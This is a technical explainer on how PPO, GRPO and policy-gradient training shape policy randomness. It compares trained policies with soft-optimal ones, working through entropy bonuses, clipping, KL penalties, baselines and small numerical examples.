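# PPO-Trained Policies and Soft-Optimal Behavior: Entropy Bonuses, Clipping and Entropy Collapse

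## What a soft-optimal policy is and how PPO trains one that need not be

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves at a task by trying actions and receiving numerical rewards. Training produces a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a reinforcement-learning algorithm that researchers at OpenAI published in 2017. Laboratories have since used PPO and related algorithms to control simulated robots, play Atari games and train language models to work through math problems.

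Policies trained with PPO usually stay somewhat random. In a soft-optimal policy, which is an idealization, an action's probability grows exponentially with its value, so an observer can work out from the probabilities alone how much better one action is than another. PPO does not aim for a soft-optimal policy, and whether the same inference works for a PPO-trained policy depends on training details that the definition of soft-optimality leaves out.

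### Values, advantages and entropy

At each step the program is in a state $s$, takes an action $a$, receives a reward and moves to a new state. The return is the sum of the rewards from that step on, usually discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per step. The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking $a$ in $s$ and following the policy $\pi$ afterwards. The state value $V^\pi(s)$ is the average of the action values weighted by the policy's probabilities, and the advantage is $A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$.

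Suppose a delivery robot stands at a junction of three corridors. The left one leads to a reward of 2, the middle one to a reward of 1 and the right one to no reward, and the task then ends. Under its policy, the robot goes left with probability 0.7, to the middle with 0.2 and right with 0.1. The action values are 2, 1 and 0, the state value is 1.6, and the advantages are 0.4, −0.6 and −1.6.

Policy entropy measures how random the choice of action is. It is the average negative log-probability of the policy's actions, $H(\pi) = -\sum_a \pi(a)\log\pi(a)$. With natural logarithms, this robot's policy has entropy 0.80. A robot that always went left would have entropy 0, and one that chose among the three corridors with equal probability would have entropy $\log 3$, about 1.10.

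### The soft-optimal policy

If reward is all that counts, the best policy at the junction always goes left. Randomness survives in an ordinary optimal policy only where two actions tie. To make a random policy the best one, the objective has to pay for randomness, and maximum-entropy reinforcement learning does this by adding entropy to the reward at every step:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(r_t + \tau H(\pi(\cdot|s_t))\big)\right]$$

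The constant $\tau$, called the temperature, sets the weight of entropy relative to reward. The soft-optimal policy is the policy that maximizes this sum.

Its exponential form follows from a short calculation, which Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017), in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*, carry out for a problem with a single state. Let $\pi^*(a) = \exp(r(a)/\tau)/Z$, where $Z$ is the sum of the exponentials and makes the probabilities add up to one. For any policy $\pi$ at all,

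$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] + \tau H(\pi) = \tau \log Z - \tau\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The last term contains the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The first term on the right does not depend on $\pi$, so the left side is largest exactly when $\pi = \pi^*$, where it equals $\tau \log Z$. The function that turns a list of values into probabilities in this way is called the softmax.

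At the junction with $\tau = 0.8$, the soft-optimal probabilities are 0.73, 0.21 and 0.06, and $\tau \log Z$ is 2.25. This is slightly more than the highest reward of 2 because it also includes the entropy of the choice.

With more than one step, the same calculation applies at each state, but the values have to include the entropy still to come. Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies*, state the result as a pair of soft Bellman equations. For a finite set of actions they read

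$$Q_{\text{soft}}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[r + \gamma V_{\text{soft}}(s')\big], \qquad V_{\text{soft}}(s) = \tau \log \sum_{a} \exp\big(Q_{\text{soft}}(s,a)/\tau\big)$$

where $s'$ is the next state, and the policy is $\pi(a|s) = \exp\big((Q_{\text{soft}}(s,a) - V_{\text{soft}}(s))/\tau\big)$. The ordinary Bellman equation for optimal values has a maximum over actions where this one has a log-sum-exp, and as the temperature goes to zero the log-sum-exp turns back into the maximum.

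The soft-optimal policy is easy to confuse with the Boltzmann-rational policy, which also applies a softmax, but to the ordinary optimal action values $Q^*$, which include no entropy. (Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, multiply the values by a parameter they call a temperature, which is the inverse of $\tau$.) The two policies coincide in a problem with one decision, but differ when an action affects how much choice remains later.

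Suppose a robot is at a junction with two corridors, and rewards are not discounted. One corridor leads to a room with a single exit that gives a reward of 1, and the other leads to a room with two exits that each give a reward of 1. The ordinary optimal values of the corridors are equal, so a Boltzmann-rational robot takes each half the time. The soft value of the second room is $1 + \tau \log 2$, because the robot can choose randomly between its exits without losing reward, so a soft-optimal robot takes the second corridor two-thirds of the time at every temperature $\tau$. Haarnoja and colleagues make the same distinction, noting that Boltzmann exploration greedily maximizes entropy at the current step and does not seek out states where entropy will be high.

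### Reading values from probabilities

Both softmax policies allow the same inference. Divide the probability of one action by that of another in the same state, and the normalizing constant cancels. After taking logarithms,

$$\log \pi(a|s) - \log \pi(b|s) = \frac{Q(s,a) - Q(s,b)}{\tau}$$

with $Q$ standing for the soft values in the one case and the ordinary optimal values in the other. A difference in log-probability is a difference in value, in units of the temperature.

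Now apply the formula to the robot with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and suppose that an observer assumes a temperature of 0.8.

| Comparison | Log-probability difference | Inferred value gap | True value gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left over middle | 1.25 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Middle over right | 0.69 | 0.55 | 1 |
| Left over right | 1.95 | 1.56 | 2 |

The first inferred gap is correct, but the second is little more than half of what it should be. Changing the temperature can't correct both, because a temperature of 1.44 would correct the second gap but raise the first to 1.81. So this policy is not soft-optimal for these rewards at any temperature, although it ranks the corridors correctly and its probabilities are close to the soft-optimal 0.73, 0.21 and 0.06. It also earns nearly as much reward, 1.60 on average against 1.67. Most of the discrepancy is in the least likely action, whose probability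 is 0.10 instead of 0.06. The inferred gaps depend heavily on small probabilities, but these have little effect on reward, so training on reward alone does little to correct them.

Even when the inference is valid, an observer who does not know the temperature learns the gaps only up to a common factor. The observer also cannot learn the absolute level of the values, because adding the same constant to every value in a state leaves the policy unchanged. When training starts from a policy with its own preferences, the objective may penalize KL divergence from that reference policy $\bar\pi$ instead of rewarding entropy. Schulman, Chen and Abbeel show that the best policy then satisfies $\log\big(\pi(a|s)/\bar\pi(a|s)\big) = A(s,a)/\tau$, where the advantage $A$ now takes the penalty into account. The observer must therefore subtract the reference policy's log-probabilities before inferring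 anything about the advantages. This correction is large for a language model because the starting model already has strong preferences about the next word.

Inverse reinforcement learning depends on this inference more than any other field does. It aims to recover a reward function from observed behaviour, for instance to learn what a person wants by watching what they do. This requires a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how behaviour follows from reward. If the model assumes that the agent always acts optimally, watching a robot go left reveals that left is best, but not by how much. With a softmax model, we can infer how much better left is from how often the robot chooses the inferior options. Skalse and Abate report that most algorithms in the literature assume optimal, Boltzmann-rational or soft-optimal behaviour (the last is called maximal causal entropy). They expect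 all such models to be wrong about humans to some extent, and they prove theorems about the consequences. Choosing a model is somewhat easier for a PPO-trained policy than for a person, because the training algorithm is known and we can examine what it does.

### From the policy gradient to PPO

PPO belongs to the policy gradient methods, which adjust the parameters $\theta$ of a policy directly. They collect a batch of experience, estimate the advantage $\hat A_t$ of each action taken, and move the parameters in the direction

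$$\hat g = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)\, \hat A_t\big]$$

In words, they make actions that did better than the policy's average more likely and the others less likely.

The effect of an update on each action is easiest to see in a tabular softmax policy, which has one adjustable number (a logit) per state and action. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, show that the gradient for each logit is, up to a constant, the product of the share of time spent in the state, the action's current probability and its advantage. For the robot at the three-way junction, the products of probability and advantage are 0.28, −0.12 and −0.16. One small step therefore widens the log-probability gap between left and middle ten times as much as the gap between middle and right (0.40 against 0.04, times the step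 size), although the rewards in both pairs differ by 1. The update does not change log-probability gaps in fixed proportion to differences in value.

Policy gradient methods can reach the soft-optimal policy when the objective is the entropy-augmented return. Mei and colleagues prove that gradient ascent on this objective converges to that policy for a tabular softmax policy with exact gradients. When the objective is reward alone, the target is an optimal policy, and the objective sets no finite ratio between the probabilities of a good action and a worse one at which training should stop.

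Plain policy gradients use each batch of experience for a single update, which is wasteful. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, report that repeated updates on the same batch often change the policy destructively. PPO is their remedy. Each round runs the current policy for a fixed number of steps, estimates advantages, makes several passes over the data in small batches while optimizing a modified loss, and then starts again with the new policy. The quantity that they maximize has three parts:

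$$L = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\Big[L^{\text{CLIP}}_t - c_1\big(V_\theta(s_t) - V^{\text{targ}}_t\big)^2 + c_2\, H(\pi_\theta(\cdot|s_t))\Big]$$

The clipped surrogate does the main work. It uses the probability ratio $\rho_t$, the action's probability under the policy being updated divided by its probability under the policy that collected the data:

$$L^{\text{CLIP}}_t = \min\big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, \hat A_t\big)$$

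At the start of a round every ratio is 1, and the gradient is the plain policy gradient. Suppose $\epsilon$ is 0.2 and an action with positive advantage had probability 0.20 during data collection. The surrogate increases as that probability rises to 0.24 and is flat beyond that. For an action with negative advantage and probability 0.10, the surrogate increases as the probability falls to 0.08 and is flat below that. If an action with positive advantage has become less likely, the minimum is the unclipped term, so the gradient still raises the action's probability.

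Clipping removes the incentive to push an action's probability outside the clip range, but the probability can still leave that range because in a neural network the updates for one action also shift the probabilities of others. Clipping also doesn't limit how far a policy moves over a whole training run, because the comparison policy is replaced every round. A probability that stops exactly at the upper edge of the range each time rises from 0.20 to about 0.50 in five rounds. Clipping slows changes to the policy, and it also affects entropy because the clip range is wider in absolute terms for likely actions than for unlikely ones.

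The second part of the loss trains a value function, a network that predicts the return from each state and supplies the baseline for the advantage estimates. The policy and value function have a joint loss because they may share parameters.

The third part is the entropy bonus, which is easy to confuse with the maximum-entropy objective. Schulman and colleagues include it "to ensure sufficient exploration" and make no claim about the shape of the final policy. The bonus rewards entropy at the states in the batch, but it is not included in the rewards used to compute the advantages. In the example of the two rooms, it keeps the robot's choice random inside the room with two exits but does not credit the robot for taking the corridor that leads there. Training can therefore converge to a policy that differs from the soft-optimal one.

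<br>

The coefficients vary with the task even within the 2017 paper. For Atari games, Schulman and colleagues set $c_1 = 1$ and $c_2 = 0.01$, and both the clip range, which starts at 0.1, and the learning rate shrink linearly to zero over training. The updates therefore shrink to zero on a schedule, even if the action probabilities have not settled. For their comparison of objectives on seven simulated robotics tasks, they used no entropy bonus, so a policy can be trained with PPO without any term in the loss that rewards randomness. There $c_1$ was irrelevant because the policy and value networks shared no parameters. A clip range of 0.2 did best on these tasks, with an average score of 0.82 on a scale where a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. Without clipping or any other penalty, the score was −0.39.

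### GRPO and RLVR

In language-model training, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, an action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the policy is the model itself. A separate value function takes a lot of memory and compute, since it is typically a network about as large as the policy, and it is hard to train when the only reward arrives at the last token. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which removes the value function. GRPO samples a group of responses to the same prompt, scores each one, subtracts the group's mean score and divides by the group's standard deviation. It uses the result as the advantage of every token in the response. GRPO keeps PPO's clipped ratio and adds a penalty to the loss for KL divergence from a reference model, usually the model from which training started. The objective contains no entropy bonus.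 The original run sampled 64 responses per question, used a KL coefficient of 0.04 and made a single update per batch. With a single update, the ratio is still 1 when the gradient is computed, so clipping has no effect.

Two features of GRPO complicate reading values from token probabilities. All tokens in a response share one advantage, so an idle phrase in a correct solution is reinforced as much as the decisive step, and only averaging over many samples can distinguish them. Dividing by the standard deviation also changes the scale of the advantages from prompt to prompt. If correct answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, the advantage gap between them is about 2 when half of 64 responses are correct, but about 8 when only one is. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes two later variants, Dr. GRPO, which removes the division, and DAPO, which raises the clipping threshold. Guo,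 Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, also credit one contributor with a large clipping range that improved GRPO's performance.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) specifies the kind of reward and can be used with either PPO or GRPO. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name for training on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as school mathematics or instructions with a testable constraint. It used PPO with a clip range of 0.2, and the reward was 10 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one, minus a KL penalty. The 8-billion-parameter model's score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, rose from 84.3% to 87.6%. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's developers skipped supervised fine-tuning and applied GRPO to a base model with rule-based rewards for accuracy and format, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). By 2025 most RLVR systems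 used GRPO with a KL penalty, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025).

In RLVR without discounting, and ignoring the KL penalty, a token's action value is the probability that the model will reach a correct answer after writing it, times the reward for being correct. One can estimate this value by sampling many completions after each candidate token, and then compare the estimates with the tokens' log-probabilities.

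### The question for a trained policy

We can test any trained policy by checking whether its log-probability differences are proportional to value differences, with the same temperature in every state. The robot with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 fails this test, while a robot with 0.73, 0.21 and 0.06 passes to within rounding.

Asking whether a policy is soft-optimal is meaningful only if the values come from the reward the policy was trained on. If any reward is allowed, every policy that gives all actions some probability is soft-optimal for some reward. One such reward is $\tau \log \pi(a|s)$ for action $a$ in state $s$. With this reward, the exponentials in the log-sum-exp add up to one, so every soft state value is zero and the policy is exactly soft-optimal. A good fit between a softmax model and observed behaviour is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the inferred reward is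 the real one.

A single state with two actions is also too small a test, because any policy that prefers the better action fits some temperature there. The proportionality can fail only with a third action or a second state. The choice of values matters too, since a policy can fit the ordinary optimal values but not the soft ones, as the Boltzmann-rational robot did in front of the two rooms. If training penalizes distance from a reference model, the comparison should use log-probabilities relative to that model.

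Soft optimality requires the same temperature in every state, which is the easiest requirement to overlook. A policy could be a perfect softmax in every state but have a temperature of 0.5 in one and 2 in another. Within each state, gaps in log-probability would be exactly proportional to gaps in value. But a log-probability gap of 1 would correspond to a value gap of 0.5 in the first state and 2 in the second, so an observer who assumed a single temperature would misjudge the relative importance of the two decisions by a factor of four.

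## A three-action problem trained without an entropy bonus

This problem has one state and three actions, with rewards of 1.0, 0.8 and 0. The task ends after one action, so each action's value equals its reward. The objective is average reward, with no entropy bonus or KL penalty, so the best policy always takes the first action. Training approaches that policy but doesn't reach it in any finite number of steps, so the policy is still random when training stops. The problem is small enough that we can calculate the remaining randomness exactly and compare it with the rewards.

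The natural policy gradient is the easiest update to follow over a whole run. It multiplies the plain policy gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly each parameter affects the policy. For a softmax table, this cancels the action's probability from the plain update, so each logit moves by the step size times the advantage. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2021) describes the natural gradient as the prototype of many practical methods, including PPO. PPO resembles it only loosely, since it takes ordinary gradient steps on a clipped loss, but the natural gradient is the most favourable case for inferring values from probabilities.

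### Logits as a running total

In terms of probabilities, one natural-gradient step with step size $\eta$ is

$$\pi_{k+1}(a|s) = \frac{\pi_k(a|s)\,\exp\big(\eta A^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big)}{Z_k(s)}$$

where $Z_k(s)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) gives the update in this form, apart from a constant that the step size can absorb, and identifies it with the multiplicative-weights algorithm from online learning. Now divide the equation for action $a$ by the equation for action $b$. The normalizing constant cancels, and after taking logarithms each step adds $\eta$ times the current advantage difference to the log-ratio. Over $K$ steps,

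$$\log\frac{\pi_K(a|s)}{\pi_K(b|s)} = \log\frac{\pi_0(a|s)}{\pi_0(b|s)} + \eta\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\big[A^{\pi_k}(s,a) - A^{\pi_k}(s,b)\big]$$

*Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) has this formula with action values in place of advantages. The two versions are equivalent because the state value is the same for both actions and cancels in the difference.

The logits are therefore the sum of the starting logits and a contribution from every intermediate policy during training. Neither appears in the definition of a soft-optimal policy.

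With a single state, the advantage difference between two actions equals their reward difference, so the sum over $K$ steps is $K(r(a) - r(b))$. If the policy starts uniform, its log-ratio after $K$ steps is $\eta K(r(a)-r(b))$, the same as for a soft-optimal policy with temperature $1/(\eta K)$. With a step size of 0.5, the apparent temperature is 0.2 after ten steps and 0.05 after forty. The table shows the resulting policies and the reward gaps an observer would infer by assuming a uniform start and multiplying the log-ratios by these temperatures.

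| Starting policy | Steps | Final policy | Inferred gap, first over second (true: 0.2) | Inferred gap, second over third (true: 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 10 | 0.727, 0.268, 0.005 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Uniform | 40 | 0.982, 0.018, 0.000000002 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 10 | 0.253, 0.745, 0.002 | −0.22 | 1.22 |
| 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 40 | 0.872, 0.128, 0.000000002 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

In the first two rows the inference is perfect, but only because the observer knows the step size and the number of steps. Nobody chose a temperature of 0.2 or 0.05, and nothing in the objective favours either. An observer who carried the temperature of 0.2 over to the forty-step policy would infer gaps of 0.8 and 3.2, four times too large. The probabilities alone can't correct this mistake, since ten steps on rewards of 4, 3.2 and 0 produce the same policy as forty steps on the original rewards. Policy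 entropy falls from 0.61 to 0.09 between the first row and the second while the rewards stay fixed. (For small steps, the fall per step is the step size times the covariance between log-probability and advantage.)

The inferred ranking in the third row is wrong because the second action started out eight times as likely as the first, a log-ratio of 2.08. Each step reduces this log-ratio by only 0.1, so the first action needs 21 steps to overtake the second. An observer who knows the starting policy can subtract its log-ratio and recover the correct gap of 0.2. Without this correction, the starting preference adds an error equal to its log-ratio times the apparent temperature, which falls from 0.42 after ten steps to 0.10 after forty but never reaches zero.

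### The case for the soft-optimal reading

The agreement in the first row might seem to depend on having only one state, because with several states the advantages change as the policy improves later on, so the running total includes outdated advantages.

Suppose a robot can stop and receive a reward of 0.8, or go on to a second state where its two actions give rewards of 1 and 0. Its policy starts out uniform in both states, rewards are not discounted, and the step size is again 0.5. Going on is worth only 0.5 at first, so the early updates make stopping more likely. The robot then learns to take the better action in the second state, and after eight steps going on is worth 0.98. But the two actions in the first state are still almost equally likely, because the later updates have only just cancelled the early ones. Someone who read the log-probabilities as ordinary values would conclude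 that the robot has nothing to gain by going on.

They do have a precise meaning, however. Müller and Cayci (2024), in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, study the continuous-time limit of the natural gradient, in which steps become very small and very many, and $t$ is the total of the step sizes. They prove that when training maximizes the unregularized reward $R$ from a starting policy $\pi_0$, the policy at every time $t > 0$ is

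$$\pi_t = \arg\max_\pi\Big\{R(\pi) - \tfrac{1}{t}\, D(\pi, \pi_0)\Big\}$$

Here $D$ is the KL divergence from the starting policy, averaged over the states that $\pi$ visits. After training for time $t$ without any penalty, the policy therefore equals the best policy under a KL penalty with temperature $1/t$. If the starting policy is uniform, this is the soft-optimal policy at that temperature, because penalizing divergence from a uniform policy is the same as rewarding entropy, up to a constant.

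The proof first changes variables, from policies to the long-run share of time spent on each state-action pair. Average reward is linear in these shares, so its ordinary gradient is a constant vector $c$. In the new variables, the KL penalty is the Bregman divergence of a convex function $\phi$, meaning the gap between $\phi$ and its tangent at the starting point. Under the natural gradient flow, the gradient of $\phi$ changes at the constant rate $c$, so by time $t$ it has changed by $tc$. Setting the derivative of the penalized objective to zero gives the same equation, so the flow and the penalized optima are the same curve.

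We can check the result on the robot that chooses between stopping and going on. In the small-step limit, the log-ratio of going on to stopping is the integral of the past value differences, which is $\log\frac{1+e^t}{2} - 0.8t$. With a KL penalty at temperature $1/t$, the soft value of going on is $\frac{1}{t}\log\frac{1+e^t}{2}$ and the value of stopping is 0.8. The current difference in soft values, divided by the temperature, therefore equals the integral of the past differences in ordinary values. At $t = 5$ the soft gap is 0.06, while the ordinary gap is 0.19. The soft gap is smaller because it includes the penalty for departing from a uniform choice in the second state.

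This is the strongest argument for treating a policy trained on reward alone as soft-optimal, and it holds for any finite number of states. It requires exact advantages, a separate logit for every action in every state, a starting policy that gives each action some probability, and a chance of visiting every state. To use it, an observer must also know the starting policy and the training time. With steps of finite size, the match is approximate. Ten steps of 0.5 give the robot a log-ratio of 0.19 instead of the limiting 0.31, and a hundred steps of 0.05 give 0.30. Very large steps lose the correspondence entirely. The update then approaches classical policy iteration, as *Nearly Minimax-Optimal Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient* (2026) points out, and jumps straight to the action that currently looks best.

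Müller and Cayci also prove bounds for finite steps. After $k$ steps, an action's log-probability equals its starting value plus $\eta k$ times its ordinary optimal advantage, with an error of at most a constant plus a term that grows like $\log k$. Dividing by $\eta k$ makes this error shrink towards zero, so we can also recover the ordinary advantages after long training. But by then the inferior actions have almost no probability left, and the third action in the table has only about two in a billion after forty steps. Someone with access to the logits could still estimate its advantage, but it would appear too rarely for anyone to do so from behaviour.

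### The plain gradient takes a different path

Under the plain gradient, each logit changes in proportion to its action's probability times its advantage, so the log-ratios between actions no longer grow in proportion to the reward gaps. Ten plain gradient steps of size 0.5 from a uniform start give probabilities of 0.528, 0.339 and 0.133. The log-ratio is 0.44 for the first action over the second and 0.93 for the second over the third. These are in a ratio of about 1 to 2, while the reward gaps are in a ratio of 1 to 4.

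For small steps we can solve the whole path. Write $V$ for the current average reward and $Z$ for the sum of $e^{\theta(b)}$ over all actions. The logits follow $d\theta(a)/dt = \pi(a)(r(a) - V)$. Now look at $e^{-\theta(a)}$ instead of the logit:

$$\frac{d}{dt}e^{-\theta(a)} = -e^{-\theta(a)}\,\pi(a)\,\big(r(a)-V\big) = -\frac{r(a)-V}{Z}$$

The action's probability has cancelled, and the right-hand side differs between actions only through their rewards. From a uniform start, then, differences in $e^{-\theta}$ remain proportional to differences in reward. Since $e^{-\theta(a)}$ is $1/(Z\pi(a))$, the same is true of inverse probabilities, and

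$$\pi(a) \propto \frac{1}{c - r(a)}$$

where $c$ falls during training from infinity towards the highest reward, here 1.

The plain gradient takes about 25 steps to raise the first action's probability to 0.727, which the natural gradient reached in ten steps of the same size. The other two actions then have probabilities of 0.216 and 0.057, against 0.268 and 0.005 under the natural gradient, so the worthless action is more than ten times as likely. The log-ratios between successive actions' probabilities are 1.21 and 1.34. An observer who chose a temperature to match the first gap would estimate the second at 0.22 instead of 0.8.

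More training makes the discrepancy worse. The log-ratio of the first action's probability to the second's grows without limit, but by the formula, the ratio of the second to the third levels off at 5, a log-ratio of 1.61. Once both of these actions are rare, their logits barely move. An observer can still recover the rewards up to scale, but from inverse probabilities, and so has to know which update produced the policy before choosing a formula.

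An uneven start has a larger effect here than under the natural gradient, because the logit of a low-probability action also changes slowly. Mei and colleagues illustrate this in their 2020 paper on convergence rates, using rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1 and a step size of 0.4. One run starts from probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, and the other from 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94. The first run is close to the optimal policy within 100 steps. By the calculation above, the second run moves almost entirely onto the second-best action, which still has a probability of about 0.99 after 1,000 steps. The best action needs more than 7,000 steps to catch up. Both runs eventually converge to the same policy, but an observer would infer opposite preferences from them after 1,000 steps.

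The natural and plain gradients also differ when actions tie. Under the exact natural gradient, two equally good actions keep their starting ratio. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (Mei, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) shows that under the expected plain gradient, if two actions tie for best and one starts ahead, its lead grows until it has all the probability, even though the two are equally good. The paper leaves open whether this argument extends to sampled updates, and *Small steps no more* (2025) also assumes that no two rewards are equal.

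### Sampled updates and premature commitment

So far every update has used the exact advantages of all three actions. In practice an algorithm learns only about the actions it tries. The simplest sampled version of the natural gradient draws one action from the current policy, divides its reward by its probability, multiplies by the step size and adds the result to that action's logit. The division compensates for how rarely the policy draws unlikely actions, so the average update equals the exact one.

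Any single run can look very different from the average. Suppose that two actions both pay 1, the start is uniform and the step size is 0.5. The first draw raises the chosen action's logit by 1 and its probability from 0.50 to 0.73. That makes a second draw of the same action more likely, which raises its probability to 0.84, and so on. Multiplying these probabilities together shows that in about 48% of runs, training never tries the other action at all. The two actions are equal in every respect, and the exact update would have kept them at 0.50 each. (Random rewards can change a language model's entropy for a related reason.)

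Training can also settle on an inferior action. In the three-action problem with rewards of 1.0, 0.8 and 0, the chance that the policy draws the second action at every step is about 10%. After ten such draws, that action has a probability of 0.99. The first and third actions are still equally likely, although their rewards differ by 1, because the policy has never drawn either.

Mei, Dai and colleagues prove that this risk is general. With positive rewards and no baseline, the sampled natural gradient gives every action some chance of ending up with all the probability. They explain this with the committal rate, which measures how quickly the probability of choosing any other action shrinks if training draws the same action at every step. If that probability shrinks like $1/t^\alpha$, the committal rate is $\alpha$. The chance of repeating an action forever is the product of its probabilities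 at each step, and this product stays above zero when the probabilities of choosing another action have a finite sum. The sum is finite under the sampled natural gradient because those probabilities shrink exponentially. Under the plain gradient they shrink like $1/t$, so the sum is infinite and training is certain to try another action eventually.

An algorithm is therefore guaranteed to converge to the best action only if its committal rate is at most 1 for every inferior action. This condition is not sufficient, because an algorithm that never changes its policy also meets it, with a committal rate of zero. Mei and colleagues also prove that, within a broad class of algorithms, any that can converge faster than $1/t$ has some chance of failing to converge to the best action.

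*Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* proves that the sampled plain gradient converges to the best action with probability one for a small enough constant step size, and *Small steps no more* extends this result to any constant step size. Convergence can still be slow. Mei and colleagues ran simulations with ten actions in which the best action started at a probability of 0.03 or 0.02, and found long plateaus before the policy came to favor it.

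Mei, Dai and colleagues suggest that commitment explains why PPO's results vary so much between random seeds, but their proof assumes noise-free rewards and, most importantly, no baseline. A baseline is a number the algorithm subtracts from each reward before the update. Subtracting it doesn't change the expected gradient, but it can greatly change individual runs. In the three-action problem, a first draw of the second action raises its logit by 1.2 without a baseline. Subtracting the current average reward of 0.6 reduces that increase to 0.3. It also means that drawing the worthless action lowers its logit by 0.9 instead of leaving it unchanged.

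Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, separated the effect of the baseline from the effect of noise. They took the baseline that minimizes the variance of the gradient estimate and shifted it up and down by the same amount, which gave two baselines with equal gradient variance. They then ran the sampled natural gradient 15 times with each baseline on a problem with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. Some runs with the lower baseline settled on the second action, as did some with the minimum-variance baseline, but every run with the higher baseline reached the best action. The usual baseline, the policy's average reward, also avoided the failures.

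The baseline has this effect because it helps determine the sign of the update. With a low baseline, almost any reward is above it, so the algorithm reinforces the action it just took, whereas with a high baseline most rewards are below it and the algorithm shifts towards other actions. On a simpler problem with rewards of 1 and 0 and a deliberately bad baseline of −1, 5%, 14% and 22% of 100 runs got stuck on the worse action at three increasing step sizes.

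Chung and colleagues observed the same pattern in a grid of four rooms where the farthest goal was worth the most. Policy entropy generally fell faster with lower baselines, and with the lowest baseline the agent got stuck on a policy that reached no goal. Higher baselines kept entropy high for longer and tended to earn more, though those policies had not fully converged either. This result is a bigger problem for inferring values from a policy than the occasional failure to find the best action. The policies retained different amounts of randomness even though the rewards and the expected gradient were the same, as was the variance within each pair of baselines. Someone who inferred temperature from entropy would attribute to the rewards a difference that came from the baseline.

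The 10% and 48% chances above do not apply to PPO or GRPO, because PPO subtracts a learned value function and GRPO subtracts a group average. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) shows that an exact value-function baseline can restore the sampled natural gradient's convergence to the best policy, again with fixed rewards. Large batches also help by bringing each update closer to the exact one, but only while they still include every action. When the third action's probability has fallen to 0.005, a batch of 64 draws includes it about a quarter of the time. The other batches provide no new evidence about how bad that action is.

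## The entropy bonus in a two-step problem, and the KL penalty in language models

Training on reward alone moves the policy toward a deterministic one, so the randomness left in the three-action problem depended on when training ended. An entropy bonus counteracts the reward gradient, and the two can balance at a policy that stays random however long training runs. That policy is exactly the soft-optimal one in a problem with one decision, but not in a problem with two.

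### Where the bonus comes from

*Combining policy gradient and Q-learning* (O'Donoghue, Munos and colleagues, 2016) describes the bonus as common practice for keeping a policy from becoming deterministic, and cites Williams and Peng (1991) and Mnih and colleagues (2016). Williams and Peng wrote about function optimization, where a program proposes a point, receives the function's value and starts over. One proposal doesn't affect how much choice remains for the next, so it doesn't matter whether entropy counts as part of the return or as a separate term. The distinction does matter in problems with many steps, for which Mnih and colleagues used the bonus in A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic), a policy gradient algorithm. PPO's loss contains the same term, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls an auxiliary bonus.

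The entropy bonus doesn't credit an action for the policy's entropy in the states it leads to. Schulman and colleagues, in their paper on soft Q-learning, compare the entropy term to a penalty for "mental effort" that the usual estimator applies only to the current decision. Tang and Agrawal (2018), in *Implicit Policy for Reinforcement Learning*, explain that the bonus averages the gradient of the policy's entropy over visited states, while the maximum-entropy objective takes the gradient of the average.

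### The policy at which the bonus stops

Assume exact updates and one logit per state and action. For the logit of action $a$ in state $s$, the reward gradient is proportional to $\pi(a|s)A^\pi(s,a)$, and the gradient of that state's entropy is $-\pi(a|s)\big(\log\pi(a|s) + H(s)\big)$. With a bonus coefficient of $\tau$, the policy stops changing when

$$\pi(a|s)\Big[A^\pi(s,a) - \tau\big(\log \pi(a|s) + H(s)\big)\Big] = 0$$

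for every action in every state that the policy visits. The probabilities are positive, so the bracket must be zero, which gives

$$\pi(a|s) = \exp\big(A^\pi(s,a)/\tau - H(s)\big)$$

O'Donoghue and colleagues derive this formula and describe the policy as a softmax over its own advantages. The policy is also a fixed point of PPO when the advantages are exact and in units of reward, with the coefficient $c_2$ as the temperature. At the fixed point, every probability ratio is 1 and the gradient is zero, so further passes over the batch don't change the policy and clipping never occurs.

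The log-ratio of two actions' probabilities is therefore $(Q^\pi(s,a) - Q^\pi(s,b))/\tau$. The Boltzmann-rational and soft-optimal policies have the same form but use different values. $Q^\pi$ is the ordinary return under the policy's own randomness, so it accounts for later mistakes, which $Q^*$ does not, and leaves out the later entropy bonuses that the soft values include.

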